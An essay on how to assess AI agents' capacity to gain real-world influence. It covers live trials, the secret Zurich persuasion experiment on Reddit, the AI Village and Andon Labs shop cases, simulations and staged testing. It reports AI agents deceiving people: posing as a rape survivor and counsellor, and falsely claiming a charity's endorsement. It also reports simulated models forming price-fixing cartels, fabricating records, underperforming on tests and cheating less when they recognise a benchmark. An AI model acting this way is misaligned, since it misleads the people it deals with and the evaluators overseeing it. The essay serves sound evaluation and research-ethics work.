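An assessor who runs a live trial is responsible for exposing people to the AI system, whereas studying a system already in use adds little harm because the public would have encountered it anyway. If a live trial shows that an agent can get credit from 30 suppliers, those suppliers have already lent it money, and some may not be repaid. The assessor can delete everything an agent touched in a sandbox test, but the debts from a live trial remain, as do the opinions people formed and the favours they did.

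A successful trial creates some of the influence that the assessor wanted to detect, and a more capable agent creates more of it. The trial is also most realistic when participants don't know about it, which gives the assessor a scientific reason not to ask their permission.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. This gives researchers access to people who are willing to reconsider and a public record of when they do. But the forum's members came to argue with other people, and its rules ban undisclosed AI comments.

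The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes an experiment that randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received a separate model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment.

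The team commented on 1,061 posts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments, which presumably includes later replies in the same discussions. The researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
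| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

In their draft, the researchers claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. If the three AI groups were of equal size, about 70 of the 478 posters awarded a delta, so the researchers measured influence by changing the stated opinions of that many people. The researchers' accounts also gained over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

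The comparison with people is weaker than the one among the AI conditions, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. More than half of the posts also dropped out. If none of those had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to 7%, which is still more than twice the human rate. Some comments included invented personal histories, so the results don't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony. The profiling was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, but it gained the researchers very little, because the personal details it provided made almost no difference.

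The researchers had not asked the forum's members, its moderators or Reddit for permission. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions in which the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told the forum's members in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to the moderators, the researchers had also switched from arguments about values to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. The moderators, who would have refused permission if asked, wanted the university to advise against publication,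 review its approval of the study, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

The university at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important, although it had formally warned the principal investigator. After the case became public, Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

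It is still unclear who was responsible. The ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all of the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says responsibility lies with the researchers because the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the study began.

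### Unwanted e-mails and a dismissal

In December 2025 the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment with long-running agents, gave ten agents a week to do as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you e-mails to programmers and teachers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes a summary by a Claude model, with a warning that it may contain errors. The summary mentions hundreds of e-mails and credits Claude Haiku 4.5 with 157 acts by Christmas Day, but it mentions only one confirmed positive response.

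One e-mail infuriated Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the e-mail, which carried a notice that the sender was an AI and that its conversations were public. Pike therefore knew that an AI had written to him, but he hadn't agreed to hear from it. Two other well-known programmers also complained, and the organisers then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited e-mail. Co-creator Adam Binksmith thought the e-mails had wasted little of people's time, but conceded that the organisers should probably have acted sooner.

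Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts how Claude agents in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. One charity, Heifer International, replied and declined to use a tool that the agents had built. The agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool or was already using it. If one of those charities had agreed to try the tool, an assessor might have counted this as skill at winning allies, when the agents had only used Heifer's reputation without its consent.

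People's jobs were at stake at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna. Luna did not tell candidates at first that their only boss would be an AI, though Andon Labs protected the staff by formally employing them and guaranteeing their pay.

In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee for repeated lateness, which had left the shop closed for hours at a time. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna had not acted on the lateness for months because it had lost track of the staff handbook it wrote. It decided to dismiss the employee after people at Andon Labs reminded it about the handbook. It seemed to Barmann that they led Luna to the decision. Luna followed the proper procedure, but then recommended a replacement who had missed a scheduled interview.

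Andon Labs replies that AI managers may become common, and that dismissing staff is one of the most sensitive things they will do. Co-founder Lukas Petersson worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. That is a good reason to study AI managers, but the company learned less from this case than it might have, because Luna, the AI manager, acted only after a reminder. A human manager might have dismissed the employee much sooner, so it's hard to blame the dismissal on the AI. Guaranteed pay protects staff if the shop runs short of money, but it doesn't protect them from losing their jobs. A right to appeal to a person would have helped, but an employee with that right isn't really working for an AI.

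Some cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 also reached real organisations, which led laboratories to suspend tests.

### Counterparties, bystanders and imitators

People who deal with the AI during a test can lose time, money or a job, or learn that a supposed rape survivor who confided in them was a program. Assessors can at least identify most of these people, ask for their consent and compensate them.

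Bystanders are harder to protect because they never deal with the agent. Many people read discussions on ChangeMyView without posting. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. Anthropic was also a bystander, in the case of the AI Village e-mails. The agents signed them with the names of its models, and some people blamed the company, although it had nothing to do with the experiment.

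A trial business can also harm a market. Suppose an AI agent has $21,000 to spend and sells each coffee for $1 less than it costs. It can sell 21,000 cups before the money runs out. Some of those customers would otherwise have gone to a nearby café, whose owner needs the sales to pay rent. She loses income because of the experiment, even though the assessor has not deceived or even met her.

Published results can help people copy the method. The Zurich draft describes the whole process for choosing, writing and posting replies, and the success rate to expect. The moderators argued that publication would encourage more such intrusions. But the draft was already public, and after the researchers withdrew access, Retraction Watch linked instead to a copy it had downloaded. The decision not to publish may discourage other researchers from trying the same thing, but it did not remove the method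 from the internet, and journal reviewers won't check the persuasion figures. It would probably have been better to publish the success rates and withhold the instructions, at least until Reddit had improved its defences.

### What research ethics requires

Research ethics normally requires informed consent, which means that people know they are taking part in a study and understand its risks. There are exceptions. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains what she would check before allowing a study without consent:

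- The risks are no greater than those of daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- The researchers tell participants as soon as possible afterwards, explain why they did not ask, and let them withdraw their data.

Researchers who work in a community also need permission from whoever looks after it. Hurst compares the Reddit moderators to a school's administration.

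The Zurich study did poorly by these standards. Hurst thinks the false trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a committee member. The forum's members also learned about the study from the moderators, about a month after the moderators did. It is more debatable whether another method would have worked. OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without contacting anyone. This is much safer, but it doesn't show whether the original author would have awarded a delta.

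Deception can be acceptable within limits. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, Irish researchers whose work Swissinfo summarises, point out that people who expect misinformation may respond to it differently. Researchers therefore sometimes disguise a study's purpose, for example by describing it as research on news in general. But participants should still know that they are in a study and agree to the use of their data. By this standard, an assessor could invite wholesalers to join a study of purchasing without mentioning AI until it was over, but could not send them orders without telling them about the study.

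Consent from participants does little to protect third parties. Heifer International could have agreed to receive an e-mail without agreeing to appear in a false endorsement. Hurst's rule about communities partly addresses this problem. A trade association might similarly represent a city's wholesalers, but it is less clear who would represent the owner of a rival café.

Private laboratories often don't need approval from an ethics committee. In the United States, the main federal regulation on research with people, the Common Rule, covers research that the government conducts or funds. A company that pays for its own trial generally falls outside it, although employment, contract and data protection laws still apply. Facebook used this freedom when it secretly altered thousands of users' newsfeeds to study their moods. The study drew criticism in 2014, and Facebook later admitted that it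 had gone about it in the wrong way.

University rules have gaps too. In Zurich, the committee's advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. An assessor therefore can't rely on the rules to require protections for people.

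### What safeguards cost in realism

**Spending caps.** A limit on losses makes a test only slightly less realistic, because most small businesses have one anyway. A limit on growth reduces realism more. Take the two imaginary businesses from earlier, which grow at 3% and 6% a month. If the assessor stops each when it has doubled its stake, the faster one stops after about 12 months and the slower one after about 24. The assessor can still tell which is faster, but not whether rivals and regulators would have reacted if the businesses had kept growing. Spending caps also don't prevent harms that require almost no money. AI Village needed a limit on how many strangers the agents could contact, since an e-mail costs almost nothing.

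**Consenting counterparties.** Suppose an assessor asks 200 wholesalers to accept that one order in the coming year may come from an AI. If 40 agree, they are probably more curious and forgiving than the 160 who refuse. They may also watch for the test at first, though this should fade after a few hundred ordinary orders. If the assessor promises to repay 90% of any loss, a wholesaler who gives £5,000 of credit risks only £500, and may check the buyer no more carefully than for a £500 order. If the assessor instead paid a fixed fee for taking part, the wholesaler would still have a reason to be careful but would bear any loss itself.

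**Disclosure.** Telling people that an agent is an AI doesn't make a test less realistic if the agent would have to identify itself after release anyway, but it does if the assessor is worried about people who would hide their use of AI. Telling people that they are part of an experiment is different, because it may attract curious visitors like those who made the sales figures of the shop and the café hard to interpret. The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible, which is probably true of labelling each AI comment. But with the moderators' agreement, the team could have announced that some comments over the next four months might come from AI. Members would have become more suspicious, and the measured effect would probably have been smaller.

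**Live monitoring** works only if the person watching recognises harm. The Zurich researchers checked every comment and still let the AI pose as a rape survivor. Checking messages before they go out also changes what is being measured, because if a person blocks one message in ten, the result describes the agent and the person together. Checking them afterwards leaves the agent's behaviour intact, but by then the recipients have read them. A reasonable compromise is to check the first message to each new person beforehand and read the rest later. At three minutes each, 100 first messages a day would take five hours to check.

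An assessor can set rules in advance for when to pause or end a trial. AI Village's summary reports that Haiku sent 24 e-mails on the first day, so a rule that paused an agent after 20 e-mails without a grateful reply would probably have stopped it within hours. But such a rule could also end a trial before a slower success, since a supplier may reply only to the third message.

A rule that stops an agent when it becomes too influential distorts the measurement more. In the earlier example of rare success, the average multiple was about six only because one run in 100 multiplied its stake by 500. If the assessor had stopped that run when it reached ten times its stake, the average would have been 1.09. Stopping would still be right, since letting the run continue could cause the concentration of power the assessor is worried about. But the assessor should report how many runs hit the limit,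 because the average doesn't show this.

**Advance notice to platforms.** Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their App Store trial only after the app had passed review. This kept the trial realistic but gave Apple no chance to object. Telling a platform beforehand lets it object, as the ChangeMyView moderators would have done. Assessors would then get results only from platforms that agree, which may be the ones most confident in their defences. If a platform does agree, the trial can stay nearly as realistic, because a few moderators can know about it without telling the members or the staff who handle complaints.

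### Does avoiding trials expose more people?

The main argument for live trials is that people will meet these agents anyway. One agent, with no assessor involved, published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who had rejected its code. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) presented the case as a sign that online harassment is entering an AI era. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open-world evaluations give institutions time to prepare for what agents will soon do at scale. *My pitch for the AI Village* adds that the public should probably learn what agents can do, though it concedes that the publicity could feed hype.

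A trial can prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a new agent has a fault that harms one in 100 of the people who deal with it. A trial with 1,000 people would harm ten of them, while a release to a million would harm 10,000. Even if the trial has only a 50% chance of revealing the fault, and the developer then has only a 20% chance of fixing it, the trial would prevent 1,000 cases of harm on average.

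This calculation assumes somebody can act on the result. The Zurich team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which were already available, so no release depended on the study's findings. The study may still have done some good, since Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit improved its automated detection as a result. But Reddit could have learned much the same from a test it had agreed to.

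The calculation also assumes that a small trial won't grow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. Tests of influence have a similar problem even without misalignment, because an agent that gains the trust of ten suppliers may use them as references for the next hundred. The number of people exposed then depends on how well the agent does, which the assessor doesn't yet know.

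Finally, a live trial is justified only if a less harmful method can't provide the same information. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) combined two survey experiments with a simulation exercise to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. They considered both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it, two steps that assessors can often study separately. If 5% of voters would start a conversation with a chatbot, and 4% of those would change their vote, the campaign would change 0.2% of votes. This estimate doesn't require anyone to pose as a trauma counsellor, but it could be wrong if people who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot differ from survey volunteers.

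Medicine has long faced the same trade-off, because an untested drug would harm more people after it went on sale than in a trial. Researchers therefore usually test a drug on a few volunteers before testing it on more. A developer could likewise begin with ten consenting suppliers and approach another 50 only if the first ten came to no serious harm. The case for such a trial is strong if the developer has not yet released the model and is prepared to delay its release, but much weaker if the trial is secret and anyone can already use the model.

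## What the kinds of evidence support when combined

Andon Labs has tested Claude models in a simulated business and used them to run a real shop in San Francisco, so its records provide the closest thing to a direct comparison between success in a sandbox and success outside one.

### The same models in a simulation and a shop

Luna, the shop's AI agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April 2026. By July it was using Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs wrote that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it dismissed an employee. The company's Stockholm café is harder to link to a specific model, because Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* identifies its first model only as Google's Gemini.

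Sonnet 4.6 is the best match. An undated web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that it finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average balance of more than $7,000, or 14 times its starting $500. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 probably averaged no more than about $7,300, since neither was in the top ten on Andon Labs' September leaderboard, where the tenth-placed model averaged $7,343. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* also reports that Fable 5 underperformed.

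The shop lost money. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months Luna had a little over $60,000 left of its original $100,000 and had taken about $20,000 in sales. The newsletter LobsterBlog gives the balance as $61,186. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes the shop as "down $62,000", probably because it mistook the money left for the money lost.

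The two jobs differ too much for these figures to measure the gap between simulation and reality. The vending machine's site costs $2 a day, while the shop's rent is about $247 a day. Luna had more money relative to that cost, with enough for 405 days of rent, while the simulated model's $500 covers 250 days of fees. But the machine can pay its fee by selling four bottles a day at a profit of 65 cents each. On the earlier assumption about its margins, the shop would need about $15,000 in sales a month to pay its rent, and it averaged $4,000, so the same shopkeeper could do well with the machine and badly with the shop.

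Unlike the simulated model, Luna also had employees to manage. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Its tools were also less dependable. In *On Running a Real Business*, the agent mentions broken tools, suppliers who stop replying, and cost figures that conflict with the shop's position in the market. Running the model for the five months cost about $20,000, as much as the shop took in sales.

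Fable 5's behaviour also differed between the two settings. In simulation it formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to Distill Intelligence. In the shop, it told an employee who was running late "no stress, get here safe", and did not object when the shop opened 91 minutes late. An assessor who had read only the simulation's logs would probably have expected a harsher manager, although being ruthless with rivals is compatible with being lenient with staff.

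Andon Labs could get a cleaner estimate by simulating the shop, with the same rent, stock and staff, and running each of Luna's models in it. It has done this for one decision by replaying the dismissal with seven leading models, and says most would have acted as Luna did. But LobsterBlog, citing *TIME*, reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and chose dismissal only after a manager's leading question. A replay that starts from that question can't show whether a model would have noticed the lateness by itself.

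### Can failure in a simulation rule out success outside?

Assessors might still argue that a model that fails an easy simulation cannot succeed in the harder real world. This inability argument follows if every model that could succeed in the real world would also pass the simulation. For that to be true, assessors must elicit the model's abilities well, the model must not deliberately underperform, and the simulation must be easier than reality in every relevant way.

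A robotics experiment shows how much elicitation can matter. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test in which the company Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra model use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in five of ten attempts. Robocurve then gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once, and it succeeded in all ten. An assessor who had stopped after the first set would have badly underestimated the model. Customers will also keep improving an agent's tools after its release, so a finding that the agent can't do something should lapse when better tools appear.

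Models can underperform without meaning to hide anything. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* describes a Goodhart Labs study that asked Claude Fable 5.2 to solve arithmetic problems without a calculator. In some runs, the tool for entering answers could also do calculations. The model hardly ever used it to cheat, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 such runs, compared with 6 of 19 when the tool could not calculate. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. Goodhart Labs thinks the model was saving effort, not concealing its ability. Either way the score is too low, so the motive makes little difference to the inability argument. An assessor can check for this by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the score, such as whether the answer tool can calculate, and seeing whether the score changes.

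The hardest requirement to meet is that the simulation be easier than the real world in every relevant way. Seshadri and colleagues' agent sometimes succeeded with people on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer. Real people also make up for an agent's weaknesses. Kaia Rivera, who works at the San Francisco shop, told *The New York Times* that she has to manage her manager because it forgets things. The invented company in Vending-Bench 2 offers no such help, so a forgetful model might do worse there than in a shop with a good assistant. A designer could make a simulation easier by adding lenders who approve any plausible request and suppliers who point out mistakes. If an agent still failed, that would be much more convincing evidence that it lacks the ability.

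Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could build influence outside the sandbox, and that a model without this ability would fail the simulation 90% of the time. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the assessor's estimate from 30% to about 2%. But if poor tools or an oddly difficult simulation would make a capable model fail 40% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to 16%.

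The argument also works only when a model fails the test. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its simulated $500 by 31, so the vending simulation can no longer rule out much about what the best models can do.

### Can success in a simulation predict success outside?

A simulation can predict success outside it only if it is at least as hard as reality in every relevant way. Luna's record suggests that Vending-Bench 2 is easier in at least one of these ways. Andon Labs designed the simulation to test whether a model stays coherent over a long period, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the shop Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written.

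Some simulated profits also come from conduct that real suppliers would punish. In Andon Labs' September runs, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier might refuse further orders after any of these.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, describe the general problem as a mismatch between the situations in a test and those an agent will meet in use. The agent's real performance is its average over the situations it will meet, weighted by how common they are, but the test measures its average over the situations the designers chose. Suppose 90% of a firm's decisions resemble those in the simulation, and the agent gets 95% of these right but only 40% of the others. Its overall success rate is 89.5%, which looks close to 95%. But if one mistake can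 end a relationship, the agent has only an 11% chance of getting through 20 decisions without one, compared with the 36% expected from its score in the simulation.

Qi and colleagues also argue that assessors should test the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools and human oversight. A model that succeeds in one simulation may therefore not succeed even in another simulation with different tools. Its success still gives assessors a reason to look further, because it suggests that some obstacles, such as disorganisation, are less likely to stop the model.

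### What evaluation awareness does to each inference

A model that recognises a test may deliberately score below its real ability, so evaluation awareness directly threatens the inability argument. A high score is harder to fake, but the model may have achieved it using knowledge of the test that would be useless elsewhere.

Claude Fable 5.2's year in Vending-Bench 2 illustrates both problems. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays an Andon Labs post saying that the model knew it was being tested and had read the paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked 12th. It might have traded more boldly with real suppliers, so the low rank is poor evidence of inability. The model also remembered that the simulation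 gives each product a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. A bolder model could use this knowledge to set better prices than it could in a real shop.

Awareness of being tested can also change how honestly a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the results hold more widely, a model that succeeds honestly in a test it recognises might use dishonest methods outside it, where those methods could earn it more money or lose it more allies.

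Anthropic's own audits suggest that a model's awareness of being tested often affects its choices. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity linked the model's awareness of the test to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company hardly estimates how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the models' behaviour.

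An assessor could estimate the effect as peralice did, by running each test with and without a statement that it is a test. This would probably underestimate the effect, since a model may suspect a test even when it isn't told. Live trials give a model less reason to suspect a test, but may not remove the suspicion. A model that mistook a real supplier for a simulated one might cheat it without expecting to harm anyone.

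### Combining separate skills

Component tests avoid some of these problems because each skill is easier to test with real people, but assessors then have to combine the results. The following figures are an invented illustration. Suppose an AI-run catering firm has to take four steps: open an account with a wholesaler, get credit, keep a hospital as a customer for a year, and persuade the trade association to consult it about new rules. The first step succeeds half the time. Each of the other three succeeds between 10% and 60% of the time, given success so far. The chance of completing all four is then between

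0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

and

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108, or 10.8%.

The upper figure is 216 times the lower one. With 10,000 such firms, companies could expect anywhere between five and 1,080 successes. More tests of the first step would hardly narrow the range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the later steps. If an assessor established that the second step succeeds 40% of the time, the range would narrow to between 0.2% and 7.2%.

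Each step's success rate needs to be measured among attempts that succeeded at the earlier steps, because steps often succeed or fail together. Suppose a firm's plan has four steps, and each step succeeds 90% of the time in half of all towns and 10% of the time in the other half. Tests spread across all the towns would show a 50% success rate for every step, and multiplying these rates would give 6.25% for the whole plan. The true figure is 32.8%, because a firm in a welcoming town usually completes all four steps.

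An AI may also be able to do each step of a job without being able to do the whole job. According to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said that Luna could buy stock, set prices and arrange staff as separate tasks, but might lack something more strategic.

If an agent must complete all four steps, its chance of success can be no higher than its chance of completing the hardest one. But it may find a way around that step. In the humanoid robot tests that Laurente-Ticong describes, the models had persistent trouble with grasping, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Yet some models moved boxes onto a shelf by pressing them between the robot's palms. Similarly, an agent that cannot get a bank loan might ask its customers to pay in advance.

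### A staged assessment

Because each method has different weaknesses, assessors could use them in sequence, starting with those that expose the fewest people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for markets in which AI agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they expect that agents for higher-risk sectors may need testing in a sealed environment first, but argue that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless.

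A system should move to the next stage only if that stage is safe enough for the people involved and the current stage has not ruled out that the system could succeed. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | What assessors do | Result that moves the system on |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Test persuasion, bargaining and paperwork separately, with strong elicitation | At least one success in 299 attempts at every step of a route to influence |
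| Calibrated simulations | Run the whole route with simulated counterparties whose responses assessors have checked against people's | Better credit terms at the end of the year than at the start in at least 5% of runs, without serious deception |
| Small consented trials | Let the system deal with 10 suppliers, then another 50 | No serious harm, and credit that grows no more than twice as fast as that of similar firms run by people |
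| Monitored deployment | Release the system in steps, with limits on spending and contacts | None, but faster growth in credit, serious harm or a major change of model or tools returns it to trials |

If a system fails all 299 attempts at a step that a route requires, the assessor can rule out success rates above 1% for that route and stop testing it until the model or its tools improve. A system that deceives its simulated counterparties should stay in simulation until its developer has fixed the problem. Because Fable 5.2 seems to cheat less when it identifies a task as a benchmark, the assessor should check for deception both with and without telling the system that it is being tested.

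An assessor calibrating simulated users against real people needs roughly 190 conversations with each group to estimate the difference in success rates to within about ten percentage points. They would have to repeat this at each level of difficulty, because the simulation errors in Seshadri and colleagues' study partly cancelled out in the overall average.

The consented trials give only modest reassurance. If none of the 60 suppliers is seriously harmed, the assessor can rule out only rates of serious harm above about 5%. At that rate, a release to 10,000 suppliers would seriously harm about 500 of them, so deployment should also begin with a small group.

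Assessors need to announce the thresholds before they see the results, because otherwise they could easily set them just above the latest score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2's improved biology results too low to trigger the next threshold but didn't make clear what result would have been high enough.

At the San Francisco shop, software already compares Luna's behaviour continuously with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs if Luna breaks a rule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor also lists the shop because of its financial losses, in *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). But neither system would flag a shop that broke no rules, made money and won unusually generous credit from every supplier in the city. Monitoring for influence would also need the records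 of counterparties' terms described earlier for field trials.

### Randomising by town or market

In trials and deployment, the usual comparison between AI-run and human-run firms can fail if the firms affect one another. Suppose several AI-run firms in Leeds don't pay their bills, and local wholesalers respond by demanding cash from every new business. AI-run and human-run firms would then get identical terms, so a comparison within the city would show no effect, even though the AI-run firms had made credit harder for everyone to get.

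Assessors can avoid this by randomly assigning whole towns to have either AI or human managers at their new firms, then comparing the towns. The towns need to be far enough apart to have different wholesalers and customers. This would not work for an agent that deals mainly with a national bank or an online platform, because what the bank or platform learned in one town would affect its decisions in all of them.

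The same number of firms gives more information when spread over more towns, because firms in one town share the same local conditions. If the results of any two firms in a town have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example of Leeds and Bristol, 200 firms spread over 40 towns give about as much information as 167 independent ones, while 200 firms in four towns give about as much as 58. Even with only one café per town, each with the Stockholm budget of $21,000, a trial in 40 towns would need $840,000. Assessors could still learn something from six pairs of similar towns, with an AI manager in one randomly chosen town of each pair. If the managers were equally good, the AI would do better in all six pairs only one time in 64.

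### Should limits on authority wait for measurement?

A sceptic would say that no sequence of tests can put an upper bound on open-ended influence. Assessors can test only the routes they have thought of, and an agent may find another, as the models did when they moved boxes without grasping them. Trials are also slow compared with model releases. Luna used at least three models in five months, so a trial long enough to show three years of compounding would end long after the model it tested had been replaced. Influence can also depend on how many other agents are in use, which no single developer controls. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that the boundary between the agent economy and the human one results from many separate choices, so changing it requires coordination. They expect a highly open agent economy to emerge by default.

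On this view, owners, banks and regulators should limit delegated authority now. They could cap how much money an agent can commit before a person checks, and require a human signature for contracts longer than a year. An owner can set a spending cap without knowing how capable the agent is, because the cap depends only on what the owner can afford to lose.

A low cap on the money an agent can commit would hold back useful agents as well as dangerous ones, and without evidence nobody can say how much benefit would be lost. A cap of £5,000 per agent still allows an owner with 100 agents to commit £500,000, so the cap should apply to the combined total for all of an owner's agents. Financial limits also do little to stop an agent that gains allies through conversation alone.

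The sceptic seems right that limits shouldn't wait for the staged assessment, which could take years and would still miss some routes. But measurement is still necessary, because owners will want to raise the limits as their agents succeed. If an owner raises an agent's £5,000 cap by 10% a month, the cap passes £150,000 after three years, though no single increase looked reckless. The staged assessment would be useful as a condition for raising the cap.
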